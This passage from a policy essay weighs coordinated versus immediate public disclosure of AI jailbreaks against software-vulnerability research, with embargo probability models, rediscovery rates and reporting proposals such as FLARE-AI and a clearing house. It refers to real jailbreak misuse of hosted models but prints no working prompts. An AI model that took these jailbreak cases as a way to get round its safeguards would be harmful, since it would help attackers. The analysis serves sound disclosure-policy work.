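Both sides can cite these figures. Ten months of secret attacks is a long time, and the victims didn't know they needed protection. But the secret attacks were mostly rare and aimed at few targets, and many more criminals joined in after disclosure. The largest increases also started from very few attacks. If attackers had used a flaw on three computers before disclosure, 300,000 later attacks would be a 100,000-fold increase, whereas attacks using an already widely exploited flaw had much less room to grow.

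The study has two limits as evidence about jailbreaks posted on X. Attackers already knew about all 18 flaws before disclosure, so it can't show what happens when disclosure reveals an entirely new one. It also counts attacks after any kind of disclosure, including disclosure with a patch, so it measures the effect of publicity in general rather than the effect of skipping the embargo.

Sam Ransbotham and Sabyasachi Mitra came closer to that comparison in two studies of security alerts from companies' networks. The first, *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?* (2012), written with Jon Ramsey, examined legal markets in which a company buys a flaw from its finder and passes it to the vendor, often protecting its own subscribers in the meantime. Over two years of alerts, flaws sold through these markets spread more slowly among attackers than other flaws. Attackers were also less likely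 to exploit them at all, and made fewer attempts.

The second, *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015), compared full disclosure with limited disclosure. After full disclosure, attacks started sooner, spread faster and reached more of the possible targets, but the total volume of attacks was about the same. Full disclosure seems mainly to have moved attacks earlier, which is bad for customers because fewer have installed the patch by then. Finders weren't randomly assigned a disclosure method, so some of the difference may come from the kinds of flaw disclosed each way.

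All these data are well over a decade old, and AI has probably made it quicker to turn a published flaw into an attack. In one case that Cisco Talos recovered, a hacker fed an AI tool public information about a critical web-software flaw called React2Shell. According to Axios, he scanned 9,180 internet-facing systems and collected passwords and source code from 54 of them. Cisco judged him to be a novice or intermediate developer. This case documents a link between public information about a software flaw and a named attack, which none of the jailbreak cases does.

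### What carries over to a hosted model

Customers' delays in installing patches explain much of the damage after a software disclosure. Two of the flaws that the DeepSeek agent used against the European telecom have catalogue numbers from 2013 and 2020. With a hosted model, attackers can't look for customers who are still running an old version. Attacks should therefore continue for much less time after disclosure than software researchers observed, provided that the repair keeps working.

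Before the repair, two of the software results work against each other. Suppose that a private report would get a jailbreak fixed in 30 days, and that in the meantime two people a day misuse it after finding it themselves, for a total of 60 misuses. If publication speeds up the repair by the factor of two and a half that Arora and colleagues found, the repair takes 12 days. Publication then reduces total misuse only if there are fewer than five misuses a day during those 12 days, which is two and a half times the original rate.

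An easily found jailbreak might meet that condition, but one that only a handful of people could have found almost certainly wouldn't. Copying a prompt also takes less skill than using most software exploits, so misuse could rise faster than it does after a software disclosure. The calculation assumes that each misuse does equal harm and that the fix ends all misuse. A faster fix prevents less harm if changing a few words makes the jailbreak work again.

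The factor of two and a half is doubtful for AI developers. Bad publicity hurts their reputations as it does software vendors', so it probably speeds up their fixes somewhat. But a developer that can update every user at once may already respond quickly to a private report, in which case publication would save less time. Anthropic blocked the technique in Amazon's private report within about two and a half weeks, though under government pressure. At Google or Meta, which exclude jailbreaks from their programmes, a private report may achieve nothing, and publicity could make a much bigger difference.

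Hosting also removes a problem that coordinated disclosure has in software. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, studied attacks on honeypots, computers that researchers set up for hackers to attack. Attacks on a previously secret flaw jumped when the vendor patched it, presumably because attackers could study the patch and work out what it repaired. Quiet repair is safer for a hosted model than for a program that runs on customers' machines, because the model's developer doesn't hand out its classifiers. An attacker can notice that a certain kind of request has stopped working, but somebody who never had the jailbreak learns very little from its disappearance.

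Attackers also have to send a jailbreak through the developer's servers. A software vendor usually can't see criminals using an exploit against somebody else's computer, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI could examine the prompts and ban the accounts in the Mexican case. This access may limit the harm from a public jailbreak, since hundreds of people pasting in the same text are fairly easy to detect. It does not help much against the first few people to use the jailbreak, or against people like the members of Storm-2139, who used other customers' accounts.

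The markets that Ransbotham and colleagues studied have only a partial equivalent for jailbreaks. OpenAI and Anthropic buy universal biology jailbreaks, but no company pays for most other kinds. A buyer also couldn't protect the public before a fix, as it could protect its subscribers from a software attack. The result still seems likely to hold in direction, with attackers using a jailbreak less if its finder tells only the developer.

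The oldest argument for full disclosure, that it lets people at risk protect themselves, applies least well to jailbreaks. A company that learns of a flaw in its web server can switch off the affected feature before the vendor has produced a patch. But the victims of a jailbreak are usually not the model's customers. Mexican taxpayers could not have protected themselves by learning that somebody had bypassed Claude's safeguards, and neither could a celebrity whose face appeared in Storm-2139's images. The exception is a business that has built a product or an AI agent on the model. It needs to know that the developer's safeguards fail so that it can restrict what the agent may do. Nick Biasini of Cisco Talos advises companies to build their own guardrails of this kind.

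The comparison with software is too optimistic for open-weight models. Software customers eventually install most patches, but an attacker who has downloaded a model has no reason to install a safer version. Neither publishing a jailbreak immediately nor holding it under embargo will get his copy fixed, though publication could still influence the next release.

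## Whether coordinated disclosure can work when some finders publish

Coordinated disclosure of software flaws has never depended on everyone taking part. Microsoft reported in *A shared responsibility* (2026) that it coordinates disclosure with hundreds of researchers a year. It issued that statement because somebody had just published six unpatched flaws without warning the company, so the two practices evidently coexist.

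Coordinated disclosure could be harder for jailbreaks, because many more people can find them and a fair number of those people publish immediately. For coordination to work, someone at the company has to respond, the company has to produce a fix worth waiting for, and the embargo has to hold until then. Every affected company also has to hear about the flaw, and the finder has to get something for waiting. Public jailbreaking threatens some of these conditions much more than others.

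### What public posting spoils and what it leaves alone

A company can still respond to private reports when other finders publish jailbreaks. If it doesn't respond, the company is responsible, and its silence may lead to more public posts. For *FLARE-AI*, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and consulted 49 experts. Many AI researchers didn't know about the existing routes, particularly those at OpenAI and Anthropic. Longpre and colleagues think this confusion is one reason so many jailbreaks end up on social media. Ozment (2005) similarly traces full-disclosure mailing lists for software to discontent with slow vendors.

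Posting a flaw doesn't make it harder to fix, but some flaws have no good fix. Cattell and colleagues say that when an attack works by manipulating a model's input, all models of a similar type share the weakness, and current technology may be unable to remove it. An embargo on such a flaw can only postpone the damage. But developers can often block a particular technique, and waiting a few weeks may well be worthwhile if the block lasts some months. Finders have trouble learning whether a block has lasted. Cattell and colleagues propose that the reporting system keep the samples from each accepted report and rerun them periodically, since a later model can bring back an old flaw.

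A public post is the easiest way to notify every developer, because they can all read it at once. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, so a finder whose jailbreak works on six developers' models may have to file six reports. The forms in their survey had between 7 and 53 fields. Privately notifying many companies also makes a leak more likely. If each of ten recipients had a 2% chance of leaking the jailbreak, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one did.

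Public posting most weakens the embargo and the finder's reward for waiting, because someone else may post the same jailbreak first and get the credit.

### How long an embargo would hold

Suppose Mara has reported her jailbreak privately and *N* other people could find it. Each finds it at an average rate of *r* times a year, and a share *p* of finders publish immediately. If they work independently and at a steady pace, the chance that none of them publishes during an embargo of *T* years is exp(−*N*·*r*·*p*·*T*).

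For illustration, take 20 capable people who would each need two years on average to find the jailbreak, so *r* is 0.5. Together they would find it ten times a year, or 0.82 times in 30 days. The table gives the chance that the jailbreak is still unpublished at the end of the embargo:

| Length of embargo | All finders publish | 30% publish | 10% publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 83% | 94% | 98% |
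| 30 days | 44% | 78% | 92% |
| 45 days | 29% | 69% | 88% |
| 90 days | 8% | 48% | 78% |

On these numbers, a 90-day embargo is risky even if only a small minority of finders publish, but short embargoes hold fairly often. Anthropic took about two and a half weeks to block the technique in Amazon's report. An embargo of that length would hold about 62% of the time even if every finder published.

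Other people may have a jailbreak even while its embargo holds. When 30% of finders publish, there is a 78% chance that the jailbreak stays unpublished for 30 days, but only a 44% chance that nobody else finds it. The difference, 34%, is the chance that at least one other person finds it and nobody posts it. That person may have reported it too, or may be hoarding it or using it for fraud.

The steady pace is probably the least realistic assumption, because jailbreakers rush to attack a new model when it comes out. If half of the year's ten expected finds came in the first 30 days after launch, a jailbreak reported on launch day would stay unpublished through that month less than 1% of the time if every finder published, and 22% of the time if 30% did. An embargo that started six months later would be much safer.

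Jailbreakers read the same posts and try variations on the same techniques, so several may find the same jailbreak in the same week. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) note in *Taking Stock* that this also happens in software, where two people using the same freely available testing tool can find the same flaw.

Jailbreaks also differ in difficulty, and people mostly report the easy ones. Suppose half of all jailbreaks have an *r* of 0.9 and the other half 0.1, so the average is still 0.5. If everyone publishes, a 30-day embargo holds 23% of the time for an easy jailbreak and 85% of the time for a hard one. But people find the easy ones nine times as often, so only about 29% of the embargoes finders ask for would hold. A developer that judged embargoes by that 29% would underestimate how well they work for hard jailbreaks.

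Automated searching could shorten all these times. Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures* reports that some security experts already consider the usual 90-day embargo for software effectively obsolete because AI tools find flaws much faster. If automation made everyone four times as fast at finding jailbreaks, an embargo of about a week would be as risky as a month-long one is now.

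### How often two people find the same software flaw

Nobody seems to have published a rediscovery rate for jailbreaks, but researchers have estimated rates for software flaws several times. Herr and colleagues counted serious flaws that two different parties reported before public disclosure. They also list earlier estimates, including Ozment's and one by the RAND Corporation, which studied a private collection of exploits.

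| Software | Share of flaws that somebody else also found |
|---|---|
| Android | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Chrome | 10.8% |
| OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library | 3.4% |
| Microsoft products, 2002–2004 (Ozment's estimate) | Just under 8% |
| Chrome (an estimate from 2013) | 4.6% |
| Private collection of exploits (RAND) | 5.76% within a year, under 1% within 90 days |

The illustrative jailbreak is far easier to find than any of these flaws. RAND's annual figure works out to about 0.06 finds a year, compared with ten in the example. Even for Android, where over 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report, only about 13% of flaws had a second finder in that month, so a 30-day embargo would have held about 87% of the time even if every second finder had published.

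These estimates are probably too low, however. Herr and colleagues could count only people who told the vendor or received credit for the discovery, so they missed anyone who kept a flaw secret or sold it. They also stopped counting once the flaw became public. RAND's figure comes from a collection that, as Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out, was small and possibly unusual. Its owners may also have preferred flaws that other people were unlikely to find. Over the whole life of the collection, 40% of its flaws became public, so a low rate over 90 days can still lead to a large share over time.

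Jailbreaks are probably rediscovered more often than software flaws. Thousands of people without programming skills can look for them, and a second finder can use different wording from Mara's as long as it exploits the same weakness. A new model may also resemble immature software. A simulation that Moussouris helped present in 2015 gave a rediscovery rate of 9% for immature software and less than 1% for mature software.

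Cattell and colleagues describe a long embargo on an AI flaw that held. Google researchers found a way to extract private training data from ChatGPT and gave OpenAI 90 days' notice before publishing. One case doesn't show how often such embargoes fail, but bounty operators could estimate that. Anthropic pays only for novel jailbreaks, so it presumably checks each submission against earlier ones. It could publish the share of duplicates without revealing the jailbreaks.

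### Whether one publisher ends every embargo

The pessimistic argument is that one person can break an embargo. If 19 of the 20 jailbreakers agree to wait and the other one doesn't, he can publish whatever he finds and take the credit. If Mara expects everyone else to publish, she faces a 56% chance that someone will beat her to it within a month, so she may as well post today. Each person who reasons this way raises the share of publishers, which makes waiting look worse to the next person. Eventually everybody publishes, including those who would have preferred to wait.

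This reasoning is sound for easy jailbreaks and people who mainly want credit. But it leaves out the value of a broken embargo, which still gives the developer time to work on a fix. In the example, the jailbreak stays unpublished for an average of about 20 of the 30 days if every finder publishes, and nearly 27 days if 30% do.

An embargo is also more likely to hold when a jailbreak is hard to find. If only three people could find a particular jailbreak, and each would need ten years on average, a 90-day embargo would hold 93% of the time even if all three published on principle. Jailbreaks that expose dangerous biological information may be closer to this example than to Mara's fraud letters, since even Davies's specialists took much longer to find them than other jailbreaks. Secrecy also matters most for these jailbreaks, because attackers have fewer substitutes. Coordination could therefore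 fail for most jailbreaks and still prevent most of the harm that an embargo can prevent.

But even a few capable people can find jailbreaks often, as Gray Swan's contests showed. If three experts each found a jailbreak four times a year and all of them published, a 30-day embargo would hold only 37% of the time. Persuading two of them to wait would raise that to 72%. Developers could try this, because three people are few enough to talk to individually. Habitual publishers can make exceptions. Pliny said in July 2026 that he was withholding a jailbreak.

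This approach also depends on finders recognising which jailbreaks are dangerous, which many of them can't do in biology.

### Proposals for a better route

Cattell and colleagues focus on disputes, because a finder whose report a software vendor rejects can only go public. Under their proposal, Coordinated Flaw Disclosure, each developer would publish a model card stating what its system is meant to do and which known problems it doesn't expect to fix soon. A finder would submit sample inputs and the outputs that break those commitments. If the developer rejected the report, the finder could appeal to independent adjudicators, who could examine the company's confidential data.

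For example, developer A might promise in its card that its chatbot won't write fraud letters. Mara submits 12 letters, and A replies that she picked the worst results from hundreds of attempts. The adjudicators can ask A for a fair sample and decide whether A has broken its promise. But A writes the card, so it could list jailbreaks as a known problem outside the card's scope, much as Google excludes them from its bounty, and Mara would have nothing to appeal.

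Barton-Cooper and Gleave instead propose that developers publish their severity criteria in enough detail for an outside expert to apply them. Finders could appeal to such an expert. If the company overruled the expert, its leaders would have to approve the decision and include it in published statistics. A company could still reject a report, but outsiders could see if it habitually underrated the severity of reports.

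Other proposals try to get each report to everyone affected. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), by Shayne Longpre of MIT and 33 other experts, calls for standard flaw reports and a Disclosure Coordination Center. In an account for the bounty company Bugcrowd, one of the co-authors says the centre could pass reports to the right companies and manage the timing of publication. The paper also calls for safe harbour and bounties that cover safety flaws.

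FLARE-AI, a tool that Longpre and colleagues released in 2026, provides part of this. A finder answers at least six questions, and the software produces a report in a standard, machine-readable format. The finder can download the report without sending it anywhere, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, agencies and databases. FLARE-AI doesn't store reports centrally, so it has no archive of unpatched jailbreaks that criminals could steal.

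FLARE-AI can also send reports to CERT/CC, whose staff helped write the paper. CERT/CC can coordinate several vendors at once and traditionally publishes by a deadline. It also has some precedent for handling flaws like jailbreaks. Cattell and colleagues mention that it issued a public notice about a way to fool the company Cylance's malware-detection model, although the flaw never got an entry in the main international catalogue of vulnerabilities. But developers don't have to act on what FLARE-AI sends them, and Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet measured whether it leads to more reports or faster fixes.

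Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house with more authority. It would grade each jailbreak, notify all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time, and set a limited embargo. After the embargo, it would help the finder publish and pay a bounty funded by the developers. Until the clearing house exists, they want NDAs to let finders warn governments and other affected developers. The clearing house would need money and cooperation from the companies whose models had been jailbroken, which could make it reluctant to offend them.

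Mozilla's 0DIN already pays for jailbreaks that work on many companies' models, but it is slow to make them public. On 24 August 2026, 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* listed 92 public reports and 767 hidden ones, so about 11% were public. Paying customers get "hundreds of days of early access" to the rest. Some hidden reports may concern jailbreaks that developers haven't fixed. Still, hundreds of days is much longer than CERT/CC's 45 days, and every additional customer could leak a report.

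### What these proposals offer a protester

Most of these proposals assume that finders want payment, credit or legal safety. Someone who publishes jailbreaks as a protest may want none of these, so the table compares what each proposal would offer that person.

| Proposal or programme | What a protester would gain | What might put them off |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated Flaw Disclosure | An outside ruling that the company was wrong | The company decides what counts as a flaw |
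| *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* | Protection from bans and lawsuits | Having to follow rules on testing and timing |
| Clearing house | Public credit, and published repair times for each model | Identity checks, and notice to governments |
| FLARE-AI | Anonymity and control over who gets the report | No audience and no deadline |
| 0DIN | A public entry, eventually | Subscribers pay to see it first |

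The clearing house would do the most for people who object to secrecy. Figures showing that one developer takes 12 days to fix a jailbreak and another takes 200 would embarrass the slower developer more than a screenshot on X would, and would be harder to dispute. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would require every submitter to pass an identity check, which would exclude Pliny and others who keep their names private unless the clearing house accepted a trusted intermediary. Of the 12 systems that Longpre and colleagues surveyed, only three accept anonymous reports, including Anthropic's HackerOne channel and CERT/CC.

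Safe harbour would help people who are afraid to report. In MIT Media Lab's *Researchers Propose a Better Way to Report Dangerous AI Flaws*, Longpre says some finders keep flaws secret because they fear bans or prosecution. These finders aren't publishing now, so protecting them would bring in new reports without necessarily reducing the number of posts on X.

None of the proposals offers much to people who think the safeguards themselves are wrong, because faster repairs would strengthen the safeguards they oppose. Coordinated Flaw Disclosure comes closest to helping. If a developer had promised useful health information in a model card, a model that refused ordinary medical questions might violate that card. A protester could then win a ruling against the refusals without publishing a jailbreak.

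### Announcing a jailbreak without the prompt

Finders can also announce that a jailbreak exists, name the affected models, give its success rate and show a harmless result, while sending the prompt only to the developers. This would tell customers most of what they need to know and give the finder immediate attention. 0DIN's public entries go somewhat further by describing each technique in a sentence, which might be enough for an experienced jailbreaker to reconstruct it.

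Any announcement makes an embargo harder to keep, because other people learn that the jailbreak is possible and start looking for it. In the earlier example, where 30% of finders publish, the jailbreak had a 78% chance of staying unpublished for 30 days. If the announcement doubled everyone's rate of discovery, that chance would fall to 61%. A finder can limit this effect by describing the harm but not the method.

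A finder who worries about losing credit can post a cryptographic fingerprint of the prompt, which is a short string calculated from the text. Nobody can practically recover a long prompt from its fingerprint. When the finder publishes the prompt 45 days later, anyone can recalculate the fingerprint and confirm that the finder had that exact text on the earlier date. This removes one reason to post first, although the finder would still have to wait for attention. The fingerprint doesn't show that the jailbreak worked. An independent tester would have to confirm that during the embargo, and the proposed adjudicators or clearing house could run the test.

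Some people will refuse to wait, but they can still send the developers a full report when they post. Each company would then know exactly what to block, even if it doesn't watch X closely. The report should also mention that the jailbreak is already public. Organisations that receive reports told Longpre and colleagues that they need this information to set priorities, but in the survey only CERT/CC and Google asked for it on their forms.

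### Microsoft's dispute over six published flaws

The 2026 Microsoft case shows what can happen when a finder no longer trusts a vendor. According to Clubic's *Microsoft tente-t-il de faire taire un chercheur* (2026), an anonymous researcher called Nightmare Eclipse posted six working Windows exploits between 3 April and 17 May. Attackers used three of them before Microsoft released fixes. The security company Huntress Labs saw attacks using one, BlueHammer, by 10 April, a week after the first release. This is good evidence that immediate publication can cause harm in software, but no one has documented a comparable sequence for a jailbreak.

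The researcher claimed they had tried to report flaws properly until Microsoft closed the account they needed to submit them. Microsoft said nobody had shared the details with it before their release. Both statements could be true if Microsoft closed the account before the researcher submitted these flaws, but Infosecurity Magazine couldn't verify the researcher's complaints. Computer Weekly's *Microsoft hits out over irresponsible vulnerability disclosure* describes the apparent motive as a personal grievance, so better disclosure terms for other finders might not have prevented the releases.

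On 27 May, Microsoft called such disclosures "never justifiable" and said its Digital Crimes Unit would keep bringing cases against attackers and those who enable their crimes. Many researchers took this as a threat. Moussouris said mentioning the unit would discourage people from reporting flaws to Microsoft. Four days later, the company denied that it would take legal action against people who publish security research, according to SC Media's *Microsoft denies legal action against researchers after slamming BlueHammer publisher* (2026).

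Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite the case as a reminder of what happens when vendors make excessive legal threats or break their promises. The order of events only partly supports this. Microsoft's public statement came after all six releases, so it can't have caused them, and the evidence for earlier threats and broken promises is the researcher's own account. But the statement didn't end the dispute. The researcher published a seventh flaw in June, hours after Microsoft's monthly security update, as Constantin reported in *The researcher Microsoft threatened just dropped a seventh Windows zero-day* (2026). TechSpot's *Disgruntled security researcher just dropped another Windows zero-day, right on schedule* (2026) describes another release in August.

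GitHub, which Microsoft owns, and its competitor GitLab had also removed the researcher's accounts. Kevin Beaumont, a former Microsoft threat analyst, objected that GitHub still hosted exploits for products made by Microsoft's competitors. Removing the accounts made the existing exploits harder to find, but the researcher later published new ones.

Microsoft credited BlueHammer to two other researchers, which suggests that more than one party had found it. According to a Barracuda Networks analysis reported by Clubic, another of the six, MiniPlasma, exploits a problem that Google identified in 2020 and Microsoft apparently never fixed in Windows 11. If so, six years of private knowledge of the problem did not protect customers.

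AI developers could create similar grievances without making legal threats, for example by banning a finder's account before reading the report. Microsoft now says it will accept reports from anyone, regardless of past disputes. An AI company could make the same promise and keep its reporting channel separate from customer accounts, so that banned users could still report jailbreaks.
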